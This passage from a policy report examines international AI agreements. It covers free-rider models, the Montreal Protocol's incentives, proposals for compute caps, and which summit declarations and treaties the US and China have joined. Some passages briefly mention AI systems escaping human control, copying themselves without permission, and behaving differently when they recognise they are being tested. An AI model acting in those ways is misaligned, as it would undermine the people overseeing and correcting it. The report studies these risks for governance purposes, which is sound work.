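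The number of capable states matters too. If a fourth state with the same costs and benefits stays out, the other three each get 12, give up 6 and lose 3 to rivalry. That still leaves them 3 ahead, so they carry on without it. The fourth state gets 12 outside and would get only 10 inside, so it free-rides. With these figures, an agreement that includes every capable state is stable among three states but not among four, unless the loss from rivalry is greater than 6. If a French or Canadian developer reached the frontier, an agreement among the existing leading states might survive, but they couldn't rely on France or Canada to join.

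The examples also ignore differences between real states. The United States and China would lose different amounts through restraint, and neither government knows very well how much it would lose. Officials who think the danger is small will see a benefit of 1 where others see 4, and no treaty design will make restraint attractive to them.

### Few members or many

How many states an agreement should begin with depends partly on how much it requires of them. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines the depth of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The paper was a reply to scholars who had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

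Downs and colleagues compare judging agreements by how often governments keep their promises to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music. Similarly, governments may keep their promises because they promise things they were going to do anyway.

In one example of a tariff agreement, two states each start with a tariff of 100 per cent. To support a cut of 5 per cent, each state has to threaten two periods of retaliation against cheating. A deeper cut needs a longer threat, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37 per cent. An AI declaration that changes nobody's plans therefore needs no enforcement, and good compliance with it is weak evidence that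 governments would comply with a limit on AI training.

In a 1998 article, the same three scholars argued that agreements that start with a few committed states tend to become deeper than those that start with many. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with an example in which eleven states vote on a single pollution limit. The greenest state wants a limit of 1 unit, the next wants 2, and so on up to 11. If all eleven vote, the middle state's choice wins and the limit is 6. If only the five greenest join, the limit is 3. The organisers could admit the others later, as they become more willing to limit pollution.

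A lower limit can leave more pollution, though, if fewer states join. Without an agreement, the eleven states emit 66 units. If states may emit less than the limit, a limit of 6 for everybody brings the total down to 51. A deeper agreement, with a limit of 3 for just the greenest five, brings it down only to 63, because the six dirtiest states emit as much as before.

Gilligan's main objection is that the trade-off depends on every member having to follow the same rule. If duties can differ, a reluctant state can promise a little while keen ones promise a lot, and admitting it doesn't weaken what the others do. Gilligan gives an example of five states. Without a treaty, four would emit 1 unit each and the fifth would emit 2. A treaty among the first four leaves total pollution at about 3.5 units. Including the fifth lowers the total to about 2.2, even though that state cuts its own emissions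 by only a third, because the other four cut more than they would in the smaller treaty when they get something in return.

This reply is weak because the fifth state would prefer to stay out. It joins in Gilligan's model only because a refusal by any invited state blocks the whole treaty and reopens negotiations. Gilligan admits that this unanimity rule removes free-riding by assumption. So the model shows that a broad agreement can be deep if the states join, but not how an organiser could get them to join, which was Barrett's problem.

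Later research suggests the trade-off is less general than it seemed. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the usual picture too simple because depth has several dimensions, such as how specific a treaty's obligations are. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off affects the first agreement among a group of states but not later ones. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds a different trade-off, between narrow, deep, long-lasting agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones. In the same model, a small first group can grow large over time.

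Whether members of an AI agreement should have the same duties probably depends on the task. Different duties make sense for much of what governments might promise. For example, China could require its developers to test open models before publishing the weights, while the United States could promise foreign hospitals and banks early access to defensive tools. But some tasks need one rule for everyone. Two institutes that want to compare test scores have to use the same method, and a limit on releasing dangerous weights achieves little if one capable state has a looser limit. The old trade-off could return for these tasks, since a reluctant member might agree only to a weak common rule.

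### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders

Governments have sometimes changed the incentives for potential free-riders. The best-known case is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified it. The treaty required a minimum level of participation before it took effect and restricted trade with non-members, and a 1990 revision added payments to poorer members.

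The 1987 Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven parties had ratified it, and those parties had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A country could therefore ratify early without worrying that it would have to cut its own production while the biggest users did nothing. Because the threshold included a share of consumption, even a hundred small states that used little of the chemicals could not have met it. According to Gilligan, the treaty came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 per cent of CFC consumption.

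Thresholds don't necessarily stop free-riding. Barrett points out that most treaties end up with more members than their thresholds require, so a threshold may mainly help states to join at the same time. A high threshold can also let a single reluctant state block a treaty. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 has never come into force because 44 named states must all ratify it, and some of them have not done so.

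The trade restrictions made it costly to stay outside. From 1 January 1990, UNEP's *Article 4* required each party to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from any state that had not joined. Bans on exports to those states followed. A state that had not joined could still avoid the restrictions if the parties found that it was complying with the controls.

A variation on the ten-state example shows why this can work. In that example, a state is 3 better off staying out than joining, however many others have joined. Suppose each member refuses to trade with outsiders, and each lost trading partner costs an outsider 0.5. With three members, an outsider loses only 1.5, so it still does better by staying out. With seven or more, it loses at least 3.5, so it does better by joining. Getting from three members to seven is difficult, but an entry threshold can help because no state has to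 restrain its developers until six others have agreed to do the same.

This example leaves out that the restrictions also reduce the members' own trade. A threat that hurts the members more than it helps them may not be believable. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy when governments use them to enforce a climate treaty. Barrett recommends addressing climate change through separate but linked agreements on individual gases, an idea that also appeals to people who want AI agreements to start with narrow tasks.

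Poorer countries had another reason to stay out, because they used few CFCs but expected to use many more as people bought refrigerators. The treaty gave developing countries with low CFC consumption per person ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties also created a fund to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if further countries joined, above all China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

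Payments like these can leave everyone better off. In the ten-state example, when nine states restrain themselves and the tenth does not, the tenth needs a payment of a little over 3 to join. If it joins, each of the other nine gains 2, so each could pay 0.4, for a total of 3.6, and still be 1.6 ahead. But each of the nine would prefer the other eight to pay, so raising the money is also a free-rider problem.

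Barrett credits the threat of trade restrictions with deterring free-riding on the Montreal Protocol, but also thinks ozone was an easy case in one respect, because the benefits of a ban so exceeded the costs that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The treaty still had to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving to states outside it. Rich countries agree much less about the value of restraining AI. Customs officers can also test a canister for CFCs, but they have no similar test for how a model was trained.

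### Proposals that start with a smaller group

Several proposals for AI would begin without China, or without either leading power, and use incentives to bring in the rest. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, described one in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and slow its adversaries by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing number of countries that supported its strategy. Under this plan, even the coalition's rivals would eventually do better to accept the offer than to compete.

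Amodei's plan has the same two incentives as the Montreal Protocol, a penalty for staying out and a benefit for joining. But the parties to the Montreal Protocol cut their use of CFCs from the start, while Amodei's coalition would begin by building AI faster. The physicist Max Tegmark objected within days that nobody knows how to control the systems the coalition would be racing to build. If loss of control is the main danger, hurrying increases it even if the coalition wins. The plan will appeal more to people who worry mainly about dictatorships with powerful AI. It still needs a lead long enough for the incentives to work, and the best Chinese models are only three to eight months behind.

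In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less confrontational scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. A new international organisation would certify jurisdictions whose rules for civilian AI met a common standard, much as international bodies already audit how countries oversee aviation. It would check governments, which would supervise their own companies. Certified states could refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could block exports of advanced chips to those jurisdictions. Any state could join by meeting the standard, so the scheme could start with a few large markets and grow.

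Its weakest part is the ban on goods, because a buyer often can't tell whether AI from an uncertified country helped to design a car or write its software. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem. They had promised to consider banning products that non-members made with CFCs but that didn't contain any, such as electronics cleaned with them. In 1993 they concluded that a ban wasn't feasible. Open-weight models make the ban on goods even harder to enforce, because a company in a certified country can download a Chinese model and use it at home, leaving customs officers no shipment to stop.

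The restriction on chips looks more workable because chips are physical objects, a few companies make the best ones, and a seller can refuse to supply a particular country. Gilligan distinguishes benefits that members can keep from outsiders, such as low tariffs, from those they can't, such as cleaner air. Outsiders would mostly share in safety from a dangerous model, but members can more easily withhold access to chips, models and markets, so access is a better incentive. However, a state that can make its own chips will care less about losing access to foreign ones, and some Chinese companies already train models on domestic chips.

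Other proposals rely on middle powers, some of which supply products that are hard to replace. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. A coalition of middle powers could set common conditions for access to these products and to its members' markets. It could also bargain for reliable access to American models, which several allied countries lost without warning in June 2026.

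These states, however, have no frontier developers of their own to restrain. In Barrett's terms, their restraint benefits almost nobody, so they can only help by changing the incentives of the United States and China. Using that influence would be expensive, and each member would be tempted to make its own deal. Washington could offer the Netherlands or South Korea better access to American AI in return for leaving the coalition, and the other members would struggle to match the offer. A group like this could still do useful work on testing and defence, where it doesn't have to coerce anyone.

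### Proposals that start with the leading powers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, takes the opposite approach. In 2025 MIRI's Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model, and require monitoring of large clusters of AI chips. Other states would join, and members would pressure those that refused.

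This resembles the three-rivals example, in which a complete agreement is stable because none of them would hold back without the others. The comparison fits best if both governments think unrestrained development would be a disaster for them too. The draft also gives weight to detection, because a large data centre is hard to hide.

But computing power is only one ingredient of a capable model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) starts from a similar cap and accepts that AI would keep improving under it through better algorithms and training data. If, for illustration, better methods cut the computing power a given model needs to a third each year, a model that needs a hundred times the permitted amount today would fit under the cap in a little over four years. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by also restricting research on more efficient methods. But a few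 researchers with a modest number of chips are much harder to find than a data centre, and in the example a state that can cheat without detection has good reason to do so.

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, mainly asks how such an agreement should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, while some weaker states with a chance of building frontier AI have not. Finke reviews earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and finds that none sets conditions for ending once it has succeeded. Their provisions on ending mostly cover what happens when a member wants to leave early.

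That gap matters more for AI than for CFCs, because a government that gives up a valuable technology will want to know when it can use that technology again. Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. Those conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

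A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and starts to build. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. Four months' notice is shorter than about seven in ten of the notice periods in a study of 86 agreements. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

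A withdrawal clause makes an agreement easier to sign, especially for a government that expects to change its mind about AI. It also makes a departure visible, which is necessary in the example of the three rivals. But each member would decide for itself which events were extraordinary enough to justify leaving. The United States used similar wording to leave its missile defence treaty with Russia in 2002, and North Korea used it to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

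The clause could also give an advantage to a member that prepares before leaving. Finke expects that running existing models would probably remain unrestricted, so a member could fill data centres with chips for that purpose, wait until it had more of them than its rivals, and then give notice. Four months later it could lawfully start the largest training run in the world. Its rivals would also be free to train by then, but they couldn't build as many data centres in four months. Finke sees a related risk in any fixed end date, since developers who expect the limits to expire can spend the last months preparing. To guard against this, members would have to count and limit each other's chips as well as their training runs, which would make the agreement more intrusive than the one Finke starts from.

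## Which international AI agreements the major powers have joined

No international agreement yet limits training runs in the way that MIRI or Finke propose. Since 2023 governments have mostly signed declarations. The United States and China both appear on several of them, but how much this matters depends on how they took part and what they agreed to do.

### Five ways of taking part

Attending a summit is the weakest way to take part. Vice President JD Vance spoke at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States did not sign its statement.

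Signing is the last formal step for a declaration, but a treaty must also be ratified. Until it ratifies, a state that has signed a treaty should avoid defeating the treaty's purpose but has no duty to carry out the rest. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024 but has not ratified it. Ratification by the president normally requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

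A state can also ratify a treaty and then ignore it, and compliance is hard to judge when a promise is vague. The Bletchley promise to "sustain an inclusive global dialogue", for example, is too vague for anyone to show that a government broke it. Ministers in Seoul were more specific in May 2024. They said they planned to identify the thresholds at which frontier models' risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement set no thresholds, so the plan had produced little by then.

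Accepting outside checks is the most demanding step. In most of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed in 2026, governments had the institutions to oversee frontier AI but were weaker at verification and compliance. Many would struggle to check their own companies, let alone prove the results to a rival country.

### Four summits

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, Britain and India. Russia is absent because Britain did not invite it.

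The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through misuse or because people lose control of them. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop their own safety policies. The only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024. The declaration is still useful as a record that the United States and China once described the danger in the same words.

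The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was more concrete than the previous text, and China did not sign it. Ministers named particular abilities that could make an AI system a severe risk, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or copying itself without permission. They planned to share test data "as appropriate" through their AI safety institutes and to work together on testing guidelines. There is no penalty for dropping these plans, but they were specific enough for officials to start work on immediately.

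China rejoined the signatories at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not sign. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports 64 signatories, including China and the European Union. India, which co-chaired the summit, also signed. The main subject had moved from catastrophic risk to access, jobs and the environment.

All six powers endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. India's embassy in Belgrade published a copy (AI Impact Summit, 2026) that lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. They mostly "take note of" or "recognize" initiatives that others have set up, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of security tools. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and "risk" and "safety" never appear. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’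 AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) fairly describes the declaration as having no concrete commitments.

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly passed two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China. The American resolution, passed in March, supports "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that helps poorer countries to develop. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, and more than 120 other members backed it (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). The German broadcaster DW reported that China was one of the co-sponsors.

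China's resolution followed in July and is about helping developing countries build their own AI. The June draft that Digital Watch published as *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) had about thirty co-sponsors, none of them Western. By the time the Assembly adopted it, it had more than 140, including the United States, as the journalist Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post. Resolutions like these are recommendations, and American diplomats may have found it easy to support a text that objected to discrimination in the AI business because it did not oblige them to loosen any export controls.

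In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet to talk. The resolution passed by consensus, according to the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The American delegate demanded a vote that morning on a different resolution, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

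Six months later the United States demanded a vote on the panel's members, and the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN member states cast no vote, according to the tally in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Newsday reported that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

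The panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report, but it cannot require governments or companies to do anything. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend any policies in the first report because they thought this would politicise the evidence. According to the same report, the United States, which had just voted against the panel, has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent.

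The United States nevertheless sent an official to the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, and the official spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. All 193 UN members could take part, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

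### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention is the only text in this group with detailed legal duties. Parties must repeatedly assess the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and give them a way to complain. For example, if an agency refused someone a housing benefit on an AI system's advice, that person would be entitled to enough information to challenge the decision.

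The convention has wide exceptions. According to the Council of Europe, it does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out most research and development. Each party can choose whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or to take "other measures". Norway chose to apply the rules directly, Ukraine chose other measures, and the European Union will rely on its own AI Act.

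These exceptions matter for the risks that make China's participation seem necessary. A company that trains a model with dangerous hacking skills is doing research and development, which the convention might not cover until somebody tests or uses the model in a way that interferes with people's rights. That gap is understandable in a human-rights treaty, but it means that even if the United States and China both ratified the convention, they would have promised little about escapes or the release of dangerous weights.

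Neither is close to ratifying. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed signatures from 20 states and the European Union, but only one ratification, by the European Union in May. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. A conference of the parties will then review how well they carry it out. This would be a mild form of checking, because officials would assess one another's countries without inspecting laboratories.

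### Military AI

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists a separate series of texts on military AI alongside the civilian ones. None is binding. The United States and China both endorsed the first, a general call for responsible military use of AI from a summit in The Hague in February 2023. The same month, the United States launched its own Political Declaration, which has more specific promises, such as testing military AI systems and being able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Britain endorsed it, but China, India and Russia did not.

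A second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action. The United States and Britain endorsed it, but China refused. One provision was that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the same principle at a meeting, and each government reported it in its own summary of the talks. The Blueprint covered much more than the presidents' statement, so the two aren't fully comparable, but the nuclear provision can't have been China's reason for refusing.

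At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. Britain signed, but the United States and China did not. Over three years, the summit texts went from having the support of both leading powers to one, and then neither.

### Two groups with rival leaders

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. On 16 July 2026, Xinhua reported that 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it as founding members (*29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. At least seven more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan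 University (2026).

The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* correctly calls the agreement a treaty, since states normally found intergovernmental organisations by treaty. The members agree to set up and run a body in Shanghai, but the announcements mention no duty to restrain their AI developers. The organisation will be independent of the United Nations, although Chinese officials and experts usually want the UN at the centre of AI governance. The World Internet Conference presents the organisation as compatible with a central UN role, and the UN secretary-general attended the signing.

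The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things that AI depends on. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories to its non-binding declaration after a summit in Washington in June 2026. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at that summit and became a founding member of the Chinese organisation three weeks later, so some governments are apparently willing to join both.

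### Who joined what

For the European Union, "members" means that its member states took part individually. "Accepted" means that a state let a UN text pass without a vote.

| Text | US | China | EU | UK | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI Call to Action, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Members | Yes | No | No |
| US Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Yes | No | Members | Yes | No | No |
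| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US-led UN resolution, 2024 | Led | Co-sponsored | Members | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| China-led UN resolution, 2024 | Co-sponsored | Led | Members | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed | No | Ratified | Signed | No | No |
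| Military AI Blueprint, 2024 | Yes | No | Members | Yes | No | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| UN panel and Dialogue, 2025 | Accepted | Accepted | Members | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Vote on the UN panel's experts, 2026 | Against | For | Members | For | Not against | For |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI, 2026 | No | No | Some members | Yes | No | No |
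| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | No | Signed | No | No | Not named as a signatory | Signed |

No binding international agreement on AI includes both the United States and China. The two treaties in the table come closest, but the United States has signed only the European one and China only its own. Every text that both countries have joined is a declaration or a UN resolution.

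Some older treaties bind them both and cover part of the danger. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons, which ministers cited in Seoul, ban such weapons however someone designs them. A government that used an AI model to develop a pathogen for war would already be breaking the law. But these treaties predate the release of any AI model capable of helping, and they have no rules for testing or releasing such models.

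### Why governments joined or refused

The United States mostly objects to international bodies with authority over AI. Before the vote on the UN panel, the American delegate cited sovereignty and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In this view, the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate anything, so the American worry must be about what it could lead to. That would also explain why the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in the same month, since the declaration creates no institution that could grow.

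President Trump repeated the objection on 19 November 2026, when he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Earlier that month he had said he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. The two remarks are compatible if he would accept light rules, or rules that also slowed China. But a government that opposes any robust regulation is unlikely to ratify a treaty that requires it.

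China's delegates stress the needs of developing countries. They asked the UN panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) as a "core issue". This position is popular, and it burdens China less than limits on its own developers would.

Warnings of catastrophe have also grown stronger in Chinese official writing. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, but the party's leaders are unlikely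 to let its main journal print a view they reject.

Britain refused to sign the Paris statement because its government thought the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. This is almost the opposite of the reason that American speeches suggest. In the debate on the UN panel, Britain asked the experts to publish rules for how they would use evidence and settle disagreements. The European Union also wants independent science, and its statement to the *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) welcomed the first meeting of all UN members devoted to governing AI. India used its own summit to promote affordable access to AI, in a text that refers to "respecting national sovereignty".

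### Whether wide participation has meant weak content

Critics often complain that governments get everyone to sign by leaving out anything difficult, and some of the evidence supports this. All six powers joined the New Delhi Declaration, which commits them to almost nothing, but China did not join the more specific Seoul statement. Similarly, both leading military AI powers endorsed a general appeal on military AI, but neither signed the declaration in A Coruña. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern, since governments can easily promise to do nothing new.

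A trade-off between how many countries join and how much an agreement demands does not fully explain this record. The Paris statement was vague enough to attract 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign, in Britain's case partly because of the vagueness. The United States accepted the UN panel in 2025 and opposed it in 2026, although the panel's powers had not changed. Small groups have not produced very demanding agreements either. The Council of Europe's convention has about a quarter as many signatories as the New Delhi Declaration, yet its drafters left out defence and most research.

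Changes of government and policy explain some of these results better than the wording of the texts does. The United States signed the Bletchley, Seoul and Council of Europe texts under President Biden, and refused the Paris and A Coruña ones under President Trump. The Trump administration might have rejected a text that the Biden administration would have readily signed.

Many governments wanted something other than strong safety rules, though the complaint also assumes that most wanted such rules and gave them up to keep the big powers on board. Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers of the Global Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. If the submissions are representative, the focus moved from catastrophic risk at Bletchley to access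 in New Delhi partly because more developing countries took part, and they got some of what they wanted, at least on paper.

Widely signed AI agreements have been weak, but that doesn't show that the United States or China would have refused to sign a stronger one, because nobody has yet asked both of them to sign an agreement that would require either to change how its companies test or release frontier models.

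## The case for starting with narrow technical projects

A government that rejects strict regulation of AI may still be willing to compare test methods with a rival. Several American and Chinese experts therefore want their governments to begin with limited technical work and leave harder commitments for later. They hope completing a small joint project will make a wider agreement easier to reach.

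### What makes a project narrow

In a narrow joint project, partners work together on one bounded technical task with a defined output, so everyone can tell when they have finished. The project can have any legal form and any number of partners. Some familiar proposals only seem to meet this definition.

| Example | One bounded task | Joint work | Defined output | Narrow joint project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
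| Hotline for AI incidents | Yes | Yes | A working line and rules for using it | Yes |
| Pledge on control of nuclear weapons | Yes | No | None beyond the statement | No |
| Scientific report on all AI risks | No | Yes | The report | No |
| Shared benchmark | Yes | Yes | A test and a way to score it | Yes |

Building a hotline is a narrow technical project, but using it raises broader questions. Officials must agree on what counts as an incident, and whoever answers a call has to decide how much to admit.

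In 2024, the US and China pledged to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but the pledge did not require them to build anything. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that the governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement, because each already had its own reasons for the policy. The pledge could still lead to a narrow project. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to add detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 survey of expert views.

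A joint report on one question, such as whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, would be a narrow project. The International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on advanced AI, is too broad to count as one because it covers misuse, malfunctions and effects on whole societies.

A benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, is narrow as long as governments use it only to measure models. If two governments agreed to ban the release of any model that scored above a certain level on it, the benchmark would become part of a demanding regulation.

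Regular talks don't meet the definition either, even when the agenda is short, because they have no defined output. Many people who recommend a narrow start, including MacCarthy and Schonander, mainly have such talks in mind. Their arguments still apply to projects, because projects often begin in talks.

### Three premises

The case for starting with narrow projects has three premises:

1. Rival states share some specific interests, even when their general interests conflict.
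2. They can carry out a narrow task without trusting each other in general.
3. Carrying it out produces something that makes the next step easier.

Someone who accepts only the first two premises has a reason to run narrow projects but no reason to expect them to lead to broader cooperation. The third premise could be true for several reasons. A project might give the partners a shared understanding of a danger, produce a less intrusive way to check compliance, reveal something about each side's intentions, train people to work together, or create pressure to cooperate on related tasks. A project can do one of these without doing the others.

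### Interests that rivals share

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common interests in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents. They collected these laws, standards, policy papers and company reports in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what governments and companies were telling audiences at home.

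The researchers sorted 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of them then independently rated how far the countries agreed on each subject and talked through any differences in their ratings. They called overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there was agreement but also important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

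| | Strong overlap | Moderate overlap | Weak overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks** | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Privacy |
| **Ways of governing AI** | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public | New rules and institutions; technical measures such as watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

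Agreement on risks was strongest for ordinary product quality, which each country can mostly regulate by itself. It was only moderate for capabilities that could do harm across borders, partly because China and the United States tested for different things. A benchmark from a Chinese state-linked institute put hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography, so it mainly tested whether a model would produce forbidden content. The test in American documents was whether a model made weapons easier to build than the internet already did. A model that refused to name a banned chemical but gave good advice on equipment for making it could pass the Chinese test and fail an American one.

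The sample is also biased. About 85 per cent of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that President Trump has since revoked. Nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies. The study therefore partly compares a previous American administration with Chinese firms. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the Biden order was revoked, and warn that the subjects on which countries agree aren't necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

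Newer statements support the premise in the case of misuse by criminals and terrorists. After the presidents met in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would discuss how to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Xiao reports that President Xi called for measures against malicious use at a Shanghai conference in July. Neither government wants terrorists to have better hacking tools. Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended this subject for official talks and suggested that standards bodies deal separately with the reliability of commercial products.

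### Cooperation without general trust

Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, proposes that Chinese and American researchers share records of AI incidents and run joint red-team exercises, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Castro, vice-president of an American technology think tank, says that none of this requires trust or political alignment. Xiao is less optimistic because she thinks the main obstacles are political and that official talks need a minimum of mutual confidence.

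A tester can check a score without trusting the person who reported it, but somebody still has to permit the testing. Xiao notes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and need assurance that taking part won't make later travel or academic exchanges harder. So a project may require little trust between the two governments but a good deal between each government and its own scientists.

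The trust a project requires also depends on how much a state could lose if its partner cheats. Suppose a state gains 4 from a project if its partner is honest and loses 1 if not. It should join if it thinks the chance that the partner is honest is above one in five. If it could lose 16, that chance has to be above four in five. A task such as comparing test scores can therefore be worth doing even with a government the state mostly distrusts, as long as the scores reveal little that could be used against either side.

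MacCarthy and Schonander would lower the risk further by having countries exchange no promises that could be broken. They adopt the "parallel" action that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommends, which is coordination in Bucknall and colleagues' terms. Each country would tell the other how it tests models and reduces risks, but neither would make its precautions depend on what the other did.

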